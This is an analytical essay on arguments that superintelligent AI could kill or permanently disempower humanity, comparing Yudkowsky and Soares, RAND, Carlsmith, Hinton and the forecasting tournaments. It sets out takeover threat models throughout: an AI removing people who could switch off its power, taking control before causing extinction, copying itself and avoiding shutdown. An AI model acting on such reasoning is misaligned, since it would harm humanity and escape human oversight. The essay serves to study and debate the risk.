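In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. On the book's website, in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, they add the qualification "with high probability" and say that humanity should build superintelligence someday, once it knows far more about how to do so.

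Their argument starts with the claim that developers do not understand how their systems work and so cannot choose what a superintelligence will want. It will probably end up with strange goals. For almost any strange goal, the best available world has no people in it, even if the AI does not hate them, because people use resources and can interfere.

Most of the objections concern the claim that the best world for the AI has no people in it. The book's online supplement, *Resources for Chapter 5*, lists several that the chapter answers: that people would be useful as trading partners, that the universe is big enough for the AI to leave them alone, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI would discover that it ought to help them. A Bucknell University course page summarizes some of the replies:

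- **Trade.** A machine could produce more than a person could while using very little power, so people would have nothing worth buying.
- **Infrastructure.** The AI would prefer automated power supplies, because people could switch theirs off. It would not fear death, but it would find its goals hard to achieve without power.
- **Pets.** The AI would not want to keep people as pets either. People keep chickens, but in poor conditions and for what chickens provide.

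The reply about trade addresses comparative advantage, the economic principle that someone worse than you at everything can still be worth trading with if the trade frees you for work you do even better. This means both sides can gain from an exchange, but not that the weaker side will earn enough to live on. Suppose the land that feeds one person could power ten machines, each of which does more than the person. An AI might rent the land if it respected people's ownership, but otherwise it would take the land. Tractors made horses no worse at pulling ploughs, yet the number of horses in the United States fell by more than four fifths between the First World War and 1960. Horses still exist because some people like them, which is why the reply about pets matters.

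The book still depends on most of the classical premises. In 2016 Yudkowsky asked the economist Bryan Caplan which of his claims he denied, and the list that Caplan (2016) reproduces begins with orthogonality and instrumental convergence. The book needs both. It also needs these:

- Superintelligence that can defeat humanity. It need not defeat rival AI systems, so this is weaker than Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage.
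- Goals that never run out. An AI whose wants were modest might satisfy them and leave everyone else alone. This is a remnant of the premise that capable agents maximize expected utility.
- A strong form of value fragility, since people's survival must have almost no place in what the AI wants.
- No second attempt. As Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, explains in a review of the book, a failed test of a superintelligence would kill everyone, so nobody would be left to learn from it.

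The argument does not need an intelligence explosion, because a system that became strong enough slowly would be just as dangerous once it was.

### How much an AI would gain

A reply to the forum post *But why would the AI kill us?* challenges the claim about resources. Its writer guesses that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion. That range is plausible for an AI that can expand into space. The Earth receives only about one two-billionth of the Sun's light, so such an AI would give up almost nothing by leaving all of that light to people.

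A very slight concern for people might therefore be enough to save them. Value fragility does not rule this out, because a system with slightly wrong values could waste almost everything people might have achieved and still spare the Earth. Yudkowsky and Soares can reach extinction from goals alone only if the AI hardly cares about living people, or would satisfy its concern with something other than living people.

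The reply still rated a takeover about as likely as not to kill billions. An AI that developed as fast as possible would wreck the human habitat and kill many people incidentally. It is hard to estimate how much the AI would lose by slowing down to keep the Earth liveable, but the loss might be far more than one part in a billion. People could also endanger the AI early on, while they could still fight it or build a competitor. As another passage in the same discussion puts it, "Why leave clever antagonists at your rear?" The AI's concern for people would then have to outweigh delay and danger as well as the loss of a little sunlight.

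### RAND's extinction scenarios

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from RAND, an American research organization known for its work on nuclear strategy, examined the physical means by which AI could cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, described it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try, and they did not count a collapse with survivors as extinction.

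| Means | Main obstacle | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | The world's 12,000 or so warheads could not hit everyone, irradiate all farmland, or produce as much ash as the meteor that killed the dinosaurs | No plausible route to extinction |
| Engineered pandemic | Communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to reach them | Not ruled out |
| Gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide | The AI would have to hide the production of a few hundred megatons | A true extinction threat, though AI's part in it is unclear |

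The pandemic case shows how hard it would be to cause extinction. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer writes that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. A disease would have to kill about 99.99994% of 8 billion people to leave only 5,000. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes two qualifications from the report, that a less lethal disease might be enough if nuclear strikes then hit the places where survivors had gathered, and that a small surviving population could die out in a later natural disaster.

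Vermeer and his colleagues found that to cause extinction, an AI would need to intend it, control key physical systems, be able to hide what it was doing and persuade people to help, and be able to carry on without people. They concluded that none of the three means could plausibly cause extinction unless somebody intended it.

The report acknowledges that the heat-trapping gases come close to refuting the team's hypothesis. But its findings suggest that quick extinction would be difficult to cause, especially for an AI that still depends on people. According to The Sociable, the report found that a pandemic that killed enough people would almost certainly shut down the infrastructure AI now relies on.

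The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, objected in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* that a superintelligence would not have to limit itself to three methods people had already thought of. That is true, but the claim that AI could cause extinction by unknown methods is impossible to test. The better objection is that RAND examined the wrong sequence, because an AI could take control first and then cause extinction by any means and at any pace. Conquerors seldom kill everyone in order to take over. The Observatory points out that the Netherlands, with 9 million people, surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150, about 0.01% of the population. The figure leaves out the soldiers who had already died in the invasion, but including them would not change the point.

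This objection weakens RAND's requirement that the AI be able to persuade people and hide what it is doing. An AI has to hide a gas factory only while people can still shut it down, and it doesn't need to persuade people it can command. The objection also allows for extinction as a side effect, since an AI that controlled the world's industry could release such gases because it found them useful and did not care about the climate. RAND did not examine this case. But the AI would still have to do without human labour, and someone would have to show how it took control.

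Control over people does not by itself determine whether they survive. The German occupiers murdered about three quarters of the Jews in the Netherlands, while most other Dutch people survived. The difference came from the occupiers' aims, so an argument that relies on control still needs a claim about the AI's aims.

### Whether disempowerment is bad enough

Someone arguing that AI could cause an existential catastrophe may not need to show that it could cause extinction, because the term "existential catastrophe" also covers a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A world in which AI systems kept people alive in misery would qualify.

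A comfortable but disempowered world is harder to judge. The forum post *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that if a superintelligence chose to keep humanity alive, it could give people excellent lives and let them make their own decisions within the resources it allotted them. If it gave them all the sunlight that reaches the Earth and nothing else, they would have several thousand times the energy they use today, but about one two-billionth of the Sun's output. That would be an enormous gain over the present and a nearly total loss compared with everything humanity might have achieved. Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe uses the second comparison, but many people who care mainly about their own families and descendants would not.

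A more practical reason to count disempowerment as a catastrophe is that people who cannot correct their rulers depend on the rulers' goals staying the same. If the chance of extinction under AI rule were 0.1% a year, the chance over 2,000 years would be about 86%. Human rulers can also turn on their subjects, but they die, and others can overthrow them.

If the conclusion is permanent disempowerment rather than extinction, the argument no longer needs a reason for AI to kill people, and it depends much less on AI replacing their labour. The main step left to prove is that the disempowerment is irreversible, and Kulveit and colleagues still list the point of no return as an open question.

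## Does leaving out premises weaken the argument?

Whether dropping a premise weakens an argument depends on whether the conclusion requires that premise. An argument for permanent disempowerment requires fewer premises than an argument for extinction.

### Three ways to change an argument

In a valid argument, the conclusion has to be true if all the premises are. It is therefore at least as likely as the premises are to be true together:

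P(conclusion) ≥ P(all the premises are true)

The right-hand side is only a minimum, since the conclusion could also come true in some other way. Leaving out a premise changes how much of the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe the argument accounts for, but not the chance itself.

Suppose someone argues that a bridge will hold a lorry because the bridge can carry 40 tonnes, the lorry weighs 10 tonnes, and the lorry is red. There are three ways to trim this argument:

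- Remove a premise the conclusion never needed. The lorry's colour can go, and nothing is lost.
- Replace a premise with a weaker one. An engineer can be surer that the bridge carries at least 15 tonnes than that it carries 40, and the conclusion still follows.
- Remove a premise that carried part of the inference. Without the lorry's weight, the bridge may still hold, but the argument no longer gives a reason to think so.

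The table sorts the verdicts of the earlier sections in this way, taking a lasting loss of control as the conclusion.

| Classical premise | What the scientists do | Effect on the argument | What still needs support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence is possible; independent goals; common subgoals | Keep them, sometimes only as possibilities | None of the three | That developers will actually build a dangerous system |
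| Intelligence explosion | Leave it out in 2023, restore a milder form in 2026 | Unneeded premise removed | That AI can outgrow human control gradually |
| Fast takeoff | Replace it with short timelines | Weaker replacement | Why warnings do not help |
| Expected-utility coherence | Replace it with reward maximization | Weaker replacement | That trained systems seek reward against people's wishes |
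| Value fragility | Narrow it to misspecified objectives | Gap | Why nobody corrects the objective in time |
| Decisive strategic advantage | Replace it with handover, collusion or cheap attacks | Weaker replacement | When people can no longer take power back |

Two of these replacements aren't strictly weaker than the original premises. If one AI system dominates the world, then AI systems as a group do too, so a claim about the group is strictly safer. But a fast takeoff doesn't imply a short timeline, and coherence doesn't imply that a system will want reward, so each of these replacements avoids one possible error but introduces another.

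Whether omitting or replacing a premise weakens the argument also depends on the conclusion. Reward maximization may be enough for a loss of control, but the self-preservation argument in the 2025 paper by Bengio and colleagues supports a conclusion of extinction only if the AI is close to a maximizer. Replacing the coherence premise therefore leaves a gap in the argument for extinction.

The intelligence explosion is the clearest example of a premise the argument does not need. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, confirms that even Yudkowsky and Soares's book does not rely on it. But an unnecessary premise can still affect how likely the conclusion is.

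### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose that developers build misaligned agents with probability 0.3, and that if they do, there is a 0.3 chance of an intelligence explosion. People then lose control with probability 0.8 after an explosion and 0.3 without one. Losing control leads to existential catastrophe with probability 0.9 in either case. It leads to extinction with probability 0.9 after an explosion but 0.3 without one, perhaps because a slower takeover leaves AI systems dependent on people for longer.

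| Route | Loss of control | Existential catastrophe | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through an explosion | 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 7.2% | 6.5% | 6.5% |
| Without an explosion | 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 6.3% | 5.7% | 1.9% |
| All routes | 13.5% | about 12% | 8.4% |

An argument that requires an intelligence explosion accounts for a 6.5% risk of catastrophe. Dropping that requirement raises the figure to about 12%, because the argument then also covers worlds where humans lose control more slowly. If the conclusion is extinction rather than catastrophe, the same change adds 1.9 percentage points instead of 5.7.

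The example also separates two senses of "weaker". The classical version assumes both misaligned agents and an explosion, which have a 9% chance of occurring together, and a catastrophe then has a 72% chance. The reduced version assumes only misaligned agents, which have a 30% chance, but a catastrophe then has only about a 40% chance. The reduced argument's premise is therefore more likely to be true, but its conclusion follows less reliably. In this example the gain from the more likely premise outweighs the loss in reliability, but with other figures it might not.

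The reduced argument is also harder to refute. Proof that an intelligence explosion is impossible would refute the classical version entirely, but would lower the estimated total risk only from about 12% to 8%.

Published estimates use similar arithmetic. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) adds up two routes to extinction or permanent disempowerment:

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Here p₁ is the probability of transformative AI and p₂ the probability that it takes over. p₃ and p₄ cover the ways an AI that has taken over could fail to be well aligned and open to correction. The factor (1 − p₃) prevents double counting. If p₃ and p₄ are both 0.5, the chance of at least one failure is 75%, but adding them would give 100%. Without this adjustment, anyone who argues that there are many routes to catastrophe will get too high a total.

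### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith wrote a reduced version of the argument, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), while he was at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization. He relies less than some earlier writers on recursive self-improvement and a single dominant actor, and tries not to rely on utility maximization. He considers AI systems that beat the best people at tasks that bring power, make and carry out plans, and understand what gaining power over people would achieve. He estimates the probability that each premise will be true by 2070, given the ones before it.

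| Premise | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Such systems are possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that avoid unintended power-seeking are much harder to build than flawed ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
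| 5. This grows until nearly everyone is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith called these numbers unstable. Low and high inputs gave totals from about 1% to about 40%, and in May 2022 he raised his own estimate to above 10%. He also described the total as a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false. Researchers might, for example, build such a system out of curiosity even if nobody had a strong incentive to. He thought such cases added only a percentage point or two.

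The premises Carlsmith sets aside still affect his numbers. His 40% for premise 5 reflects a hope that people would respond to worsening failures with product recalls, new laws and international agreements. He thinks this is less likely to work if capabilities rise very quickly, for instance because AI has automated AI research. His figure is therefore an average over fast and slow cases, like the worked example's 45% chance of losing control once misaligned agents exist. A reader who expects an intelligence explosion can accept his argument and still give premise 5 a much higher probability.

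### Whether long chains understate the risk

Soares thought 5% was much too low. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he objected to both the estimates and the method. He argued that if people try to look reasonably uncertain about each of n steps, their answer will drift towards 1 in 2ⁿ, which is about 1.5% for six steps and 12.5% for three, whatever the subject. MIRI researchers call this the multiple-stage fallacy.

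Multiplying is not itself a mistake, as long as each probability takes the earlier steps as given. Suppose, again with invented figures, that alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy. If it is hard, each of three steps towards catastrophe has a 90% chance, and if it is easy, each has a 10% chance. Someone who considers each step separately will give it 50%, for a total of 12.5%. But the true chance of all three is

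0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³ ≈ 36%

Once the first step has happened, alignment is probably hard, so the chance of the second step rises to 82% and of the third to 89%. Multiplying 50%, 82% and 89% gives the right answer. Forecasters go wrong when they fail to imagine how much they would have learned from the earlier steps.

Carlsmith had anticipated part of this criticism and tested his estimate with a shorter argument. He gave its three premises 65%, 35% and 20%, and multiplying them again gave about 5%. This is weak evidence that the number of steps did not matter, because he had deliberately tried to keep his figures consistent. Soares's own numbers are a more useful check. He got 77% with three premises and 69% with all six, and took the gap as a sign that he had not fully corrected for the fallacy. But that gap is much smaller than the one between his 69% and Carlsmith's 5% on the same six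 premises, and most of the larger gap must come from disagreements about the world.

Soares also thought that the argument's structure made survival seem more likely. In Carlsmith's version, a catastrophe requires every premise to hold, so humanity survives if any one fails. Soares reversed this with an example in which survival requires at least twenty years to prepare, fairly easy alignment, and a competent research culture. Assigning these probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% gives a 22.5% chance of survival. Carlsmith replied that people might survive without all three. Critics make the same objection to long arguments for doom, that the list leaves out other ways to reach the outcome.

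Carlsmith's broader reply was that some claims do have many parts. A forecast that lightning will strike you while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery, should get a very low probability. A good argument should have as many steps as there are separate things to be uncertain about. He thought reasonable people could be separately uncertain about when such AI will arrive, whether alignment is hard, and whether people will fail to cope, so dividing the argument into three steps did not seem artificial to him.

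A later exchange shows how easily the correction goes wrong in practice. A philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog estimated the risk in a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book:

- a 90% chance that people build superintelligent agents
- a 30% chance that ordinary training fails to make them safe
- a 30% chance that better alignment methods fail too
- a 40% chance that people do not stop after a near miss
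- an 80% chance that the AI can then defeat humanity

Multiplying the figures gives 2.6%. The blogger knew about the fallacy and said that each figure took the earlier ones as given. Harms replied that saying so is not enough. The second and third figures illustrate the difficulty. If a company's normal methods fail to make AI safe, the problem is probably harder than people had hoped, so better methods are less likely to work than they had seemed. Harms also listed routes missing from the chain, including gradual disempowerment and deliberate misuse, though the blogger had estimated misuse separately.

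Harms also gave an example of the opposite error. If someone divides the next century into single years and gives people a 99% chance of surviving AI in each, the chance of extinction by the end is 63%. But nobody has a good reason to choose 99% for 2093 instead of 99.9%, and using 99.9% for every year would give about 10%. Dividing a question into many steps can therefore raise the estimated probability of extinction as easily as lower it, depending on whether the steps are required for survival or for extinction.

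### What short arguments hide

Carlsmith warned that someone who reduces an argument to very few premises, or forecasts the conclusion directly, may overlook how many things have to be true.

One reader on an effective altruism forum thought Bengio's 2023 argument about rogue AI left out key steps, because a rogue AI would have to overcome a humanity with powerful AI systems of its own, not just the humanity of 2023.

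The reader suggested several ways to fill the gap. Alignment might be so hard that nobody has a trustworthy AI to defend them, or attack might be easier than defence. Most developers might be too careful to build strong systems, while one reckless group builds them anyway. Another participant suggested that AI could improve so fast that the rogue system would face a world much like that of 2023, which would bring back the premise Bengio had left out.

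The criticism is a fair objection to a case for doom, but Bengio claimed only that a rogue AI was possible, and the formula in his FAQ has a separate term for human defences. Readers who know only the short version of the argument may not notice that the risk depends on those defences.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) sets out the steps needed for a sudden catastrophe to become existential. A dangerous process has to have serious real-world effects and spread widely, attempts to stop it have to fail, and the damage has to reach the scale of a civilization. Efforts to preserve or rebuild society then have to fail too. They argue that each step needs its own evidence, so proving that an AI can deceive its testers does little to show whether survivors could rebuild. Gradual disempowerment has fewer steps, but its permanence still needs an argument.

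A premise can also hide several steps inside a single word. Three arguments conclude that advanced AI will be "goal-directed": companies will want such systems, training may produce them by accident, and pressure towards coherence may strengthen their goals. Grace points out that these arguments may not be about the same property. A company may want software that plans a marketing campaign, whereas the case for disaster needs a system that would seize the world's resources to win more customers. She adds that even if all these pressures exist, nobody knows how strong they are or how goal-directed a system has to be before it is dangerous.

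### Agreement, tests and policy

Joint statements leave out premises so that people who disagree about them can sign, but the signers may then want different policies. For example, two readers might accept the figures in the worked example except those for the explosion and the slow route.

| | Reader A | Reader B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an explosion | 80% | 5% |
| Chance of losing control without one | 5% | 60% |
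| Total risk of existential catastrophe | 18% | 16% |
| Risk if governments prevent an explosion | 1.4% | 16% |

Both readers could sign a statement that the risk is around one in six. But if a government offered to limit automated AI research, Reader A would think the limit nearly solved the problem and Reader B would think it achieved almost nothing. The statement is still useful because it can persuade governments to pay attention, but they can't use it to decide what to do.

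The choice of conclusion also matters for policy. With the original figures, preventing an explosion would cut the risk of existential catastrophe by a third, but the risk of extinction by two thirds, from 8.4% to 2.7%. A government that mainly fears extinction therefore has a strong reason to care about an explosion, even though extinction could happen without one.

Assumptions about what AI can do also affect policy. *Set Sail For Fail?*, an essay on the science blog Nintil, argues that AI could be dangerous without self-improvement, advanced nanotechnology or superhuman persuasion. It recommends using only the premises a conclusion needs, though it accepts that additional ones can reveal further risks. The AI it describes is fast, has a perfect memory and plans better than people can. On these assumptions, making society more resilient could improve people's odds in a conflict with AI,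 and might even be easier than alignment. If the AI can instead build invisible weapons in a day, preparing for a conflict seems pointless. However, the essay assumes without argument that safety research has failed and that the AI has a hostile goal, so it reduces only the premises about capabilities.

A low estimate can also mislead policymakers if it already counts on their response. The blogger's 10% chance that people never build superintelligence included the possibility of a global ban. Harms objected to treating that possibility as reassuring, since MIRI's warning is about what happens if people build superintelligence. Only an estimate of the risk if nobody acts helps a government decide whether to act.

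Precise premises are easier to test. Carlsmith chose 2070 partly because many of his readers could expect to live to see whether he was right. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) recast his premises as closely related claims that can be assessed separately. Some concern properties that researchers can look for in present systems, such as whether an AI can tell training from deployment. The final claims, about permanent disempowerment, cannot be checked in advance this way.

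Even the biggest disagreement between Soares and Carlsmith leads them to different predictions. Soares expects few AI failures that cause a trillion dollars of damage without killing everyone, because he thinks systems will pass quickly through the range of ability where this could happen. Carlsmith expects more of them, although he said he was considering moving closer to Soares's view. If a disaster on that scale happened and people contained it, that would support Carlsmith's prediction.

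Claims that something "could" happen seldom lead to testable predictions. Good's premise of an intelligence explosion was strong enough that economists could test it by estimating the returns to research. The weaker claim that AI might escape human control is more likely to be true, but no single observation in the next few years would refute it. Scientists who argue only from possibilities are therefore harder to prove wrong, and their critics learn less from what happens.

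## Why the two groups' probabilities differ

The concerned scientists mostly argue that AI could cause a catastrophe, but interviewers keep asking them how likely one is. Hinton usually answers 10–20%, while Yudkowsky and Soares think a catastrophe is very likely if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods. They disagree by less than these answers suggest, because the answers cover different events and periods, and Hinton's is not quite his own view.

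### Hinton's figures

On their book's website, in *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, Yudkowsky and Soares quote Hinton as saying in 2024 that he put the existential threat above 50%. Hinton explained that he does not usually say this because other people think the risk is lower. He arrived at his estimate of 10–20% by taking into account the opinions of everyone he knows.

The event and the period that a probability covers also vary. *Does AI pose an existential risk?*, from the Australian university QUT, gives Hinton's 10–20% as the chance of human extinction within three decades. *'We're creating alien beings'* (Constantin, 2026) gives it as the chance that AI wipes out humanity "in the coming decades", and adds that Hinton did not mean it as a specific prediction.

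In September 2026 a BBC presenter asked him about a claim by Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, that AI had a greater than 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade. Hinton replied that 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", though nobody knew how to make one, as NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026) reports. He also called it "very foolish" to assume a risk as low as 1%, according to NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*

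This sounds like the lower end of his usual range, but it is more alarming, because a 10–20% risk spread evenly over thirty years would put only about 3.5–7% in the first ten. His timeline has also shortened. *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026), on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), reports that he now thinks the danger may be ten years away or less. Still, he was responding to someone else's number, and he might have accepted 7% or 15% as readily.

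### What the published figures count

In July 2023, Bengio told the Australian broadcaster ABC that he got about 20% by combining rough guesses. He saw an even chance of human-level AI within a decade, a better than even chance that the AI, or people using it, would then attack humanity on a large scale, and perhaps an even chance of holding off the attack. These are the steps of the formula in his FAQ, and they multiply to 20% if the second is about 80%. Russell does not seem to have published a figure of his own.

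In the other group, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, told the New York Times in 2024 that there was a 70% chance AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity. Christiano published his estimates in April 2023, before he became as worried as he is now. Bostrom's best-known figure dates from 2002 and covers every kind of existential disaster.

| Who and when | Event | Window or condition | Probability |
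|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, own view, 2024 | The "existential threat" | None stated | Over 50% |
| Hinton, usual answer | AI wipes out humanity | Coming decades | 10–20% |
| Hinton, September 2026 | AI kills everyone | Ten years | About 10% |
| Bengio, 2023 | A catastrophic outcome | Human-level AI within about a decade | About 20% |
| AI Impacts respondents, 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | 100 years | Median 5%, mean about 14% |
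| Yudkowsky, 2025 | Everyone dies | If anyone builds superintelligence with present methods | "High probability"; others usually report over 95% |
| Soares, 2021 | Power-seeking AI causes an existential catastrophe | By 2070 | 69–77% |
| Carlsmith, 2021 and 2022 | The same | By 2070 | 5%, later over 10% |
| Kokotajlo, 2024 | AI destroys or catastrophically harms humanity | None stated | 70% |
| Christiano, 2023 | AI takeover | None | 22% |
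| Christiano, 2023 | Most people die | Within ten years of powerful AI | 20% |
| Christiano, 2023 | Humanity irreversibly ruins its future | Within ten years of powerful AI | 46% |
| Bostrom, 2002 | Any existential disaster | None; all causes | At least 25% |

Christiano's three answers show how much a probability depends on which event it describes. An interviewer could truthfully report his figure as 20% or 46%. Ryan Greenblatt makes a similar distinction in a comment on the forecasting study discussed below. He thinks extinction may be about a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes from AI in general.

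The two groups' probabilities differ partly because they assume different conditions. Yudkowsky's claim is about what happens if people build superintelligence, while Hinton's figure also covers futures in which they hold back or learn how to make it safe. Someone who puts the risk at 95% if people go ahead, and gives governments an even chance of stopping them, has an overall estimate of about 48%.

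The survey's mean is almost three times its median because a minority of respondents gave very high answers. Hinton's usual figure is close to the mean but well above what a typical researcher reports.

Soares's and Carlsmith's estimates are the most directly comparable because they cover the same event over the same period, and they differ by a factor of seven or more. This is the largest gap between well-matched estimates in the table, and neither Soares nor Carlsmith is a machine learning scientist. Both come from the community that developed the classical argument, so its members do not all give the same high probability.

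### A decomposition with invented figures

Suppose one estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction within thirty years is 85% and another is 10%. Each can be divided into four steps, with the probability of each step taking the earlier ones as given. All the figures are invented, and other divisions would fit the totals equally well.

| Step | High | Low | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|
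| People build superintelligence | 90% | 80% | 1.1 |
| Its goals conflict with human survival | 98% | 45% | 2.2 |
| People fail to correct or stop it | 97% | 45% | 2.2 |
| Everyone dies | 99% | 60% | 1.7 |
| All four | 85% | 10% | 8.7 |

The published timelines give some support for the first row only. Hinton expects AI more intelligent than people within about ten years, so he cannot differ much from Yudkowsky on whether it will exist in thirty years. Nearly all of the ratio has to come from the later steps, and nobody has published how much each one contributes.

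Those are also the steps where the scientists changed the classical premises. The second step is close to certain if human values are fragile, the third if there is a fast takeoff or a decisive strategic advantage, and the fourth if the AI has a goal that can never be fully achieved. Differences over the premises could therefore account for the whole factor of eight.

A person could accept that nearly right values are disastrous and still write 45% in the second row, because they expect researchers to get the values right. The low probabilities in that column could therefore come from optimism about the work rather than from rejecting the premise. Hinton told the BBC that people have to work out how to design AI "so that it won't want to" get rid of them. Yudkowsky and Soares think researchers could get the values right only after far more work than anyone now plans to do.

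The premises seem to explain only part of the gap. Soares and Carlsmith reached very different probabilities from the same six premises, and Hinton's own estimate is above 50% even though he leaves several classical premises out of his argument.

If Yudkowsky's probability is 95%, Hinton's own view is 50% and his usual answer is 15%, then Yudkowsky's figure is 6.3 times Hinton's usual answer. Hinton's adjustment for other people's opinions accounts for a factor of 3.3, and his own disagreement with Yudkowsky for a factor of 1.9. By this measure, deference explains more of the gap than the premises do.

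In odds, a probability of 95% is 19 to 1 in favour, 50% is 1 to 1, and 15% is about 5.7 to 1 against. On this scale the disagreement with Yudkowsky becomes the bigger part of the gap, a factor of 19 compared with 5.7. Odds better measure how much evidence it would take to move someone from one view to the other, while probabilities better measure how much harm each person expects. Deference accounts for between a third and two thirds of the gap, depending on the measure.

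### What happened when sceptics and worried experts worked together

The Forecasting Research Institute has studied a wider gap, between people who are worried about AI and people who are not. In its 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

The institute followed this with an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports that 11 concerned experts and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, spent eight weeks in April and May 2023 reading, forecasting and arguing. Hinton and Yudkowsky would both have belonged in the concerned group, so the study does not directly test why those two differ.

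| Median forecast | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| The same, at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI better than people in over 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| Year AI displaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |
| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

Rosenberg and colleagues defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse that keeps the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. A world in which AI systems permanently ruled over billions of people would not normally count. The AI Impacts question also includes permanent and severe disempowerment, so its 5% and the sceptics' 0.12% are probabilities of different outcomes.

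They tested four explanations for the disagreement.

The first explanation was that the participants had not engaged properly or had misunderstood each other. Rosenberg and colleagues found moderate evidence against this. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned expert 31, and each group could summarize the other's arguments well. Even the small fall in the concerned group's median was partly due to outside events. Six of its members lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun paying attention to AI risk after GPT-4.

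The second possible explanation was that the groups expected different things to happen by 2030, but this explained little. One of the best short-term questions the researchers found was whether METR or a similar group would discover that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. They calculated that learning the answer would, on average, reduce a gap of 22.7 percentage points by only about 1.2 points.

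The sceptics were mostly unmoved by theory but said demonstrations of this kind would change their minds. The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, three years after their forecasts, is the sort of event they had in mind, though it might not meet the exact wording of the question.

The third explanation, different expectations about the long run, had substantial support. Both groups expected very capable AI this century, so that expectation cannot explain why one group's probability is about 170 times the other's. Rosenberg and colleagues traced the gap to four questions about what happens after that: when AI will far surpass people in every domain, how often it will develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing everyone will remain difficult, and how well society will respond.

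Differences on four questions can multiply into a much larger one. Dividing each group's final figure by its probability of very capable AI leaves about 23% for the concerned group and 0.13% for the sceptics. Someone who answered 69% to each of the four questions and multiplied the answers would get the first figure, and someone who answered 19% to each would get the second, though neither answer is extreme. This calculation is rough, because medians do not multiply exactly and nobody asked the participants to split their estimates this way.

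Over a thousand years, the two groups' probabilities nearly agree. But the thousand-year question also covers milder outcomes, including a 50% fall in population or very low well-being, so the study cannot show how much of the agreement comes from the longer period and how much from the broader range of outcomes.

The fourth explanation was a difference in worldview. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what happened to other large mammals when people arrived on their continents. The concerned group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, which the sceptics doubted were very useful for forecasting. These starting points are hard to argue about, which may be why the 22 participants barely changed their probabilities even though they understood each other.

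You On AI's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a brief entry in an online guide, reports that a September 2025 follow-up to the 2022 tournament found that both groups had badly underestimated short-term AI progress. Superforecasters had given a probability of only 9.7% to benchmark results that AI went on to achieve. This counts against the assumption of slow change and should lead a sceptic to set an earlier date for AI that far surpasses people, but it has little bearing on the other three questions.

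Field found that the least concerned experts were also the least familiar with safety concepts, which suggests that some disagreement comes from unfamiliarity. This is compatible with the previous result, because a researcher who has never heard of instrumental convergence might change their mind on learning about it, while a forecaster who has studied the arguments for 80 hours has already had that chance.

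### Deference, selection and distrust of numbers

Hinton's habit of adjusting his estimate for other people's views is reasonable. If well-informed colleagues reach a lower figure from the same evidence, he may have missed something. But the adjusted figures mislead people who treat them as independent opinions. Suppose five experts privately think the risk is 50% and five think it is 2%. If all ten report the average, the public sees ten experts agree on 26% and can't tell how sharply their private estimates differed.

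Rosenberg and colleagues also found that people in both groups expected to learn a lot from whether their peers changed their minds by 2030. The researchers thought the more likely reason was that a trusted person's change of mind signals new evidence, but they could not rule out social pressure.

Coxon describes another kind of pressure. According to Phoenix, he wrote that executives and senior researchers at AI companies speak cautiously in the media but express fear in private. If so, the probabilities they give publicly are lower than the ones they believe. This is one person's account, and he gave it while resigning in protest.

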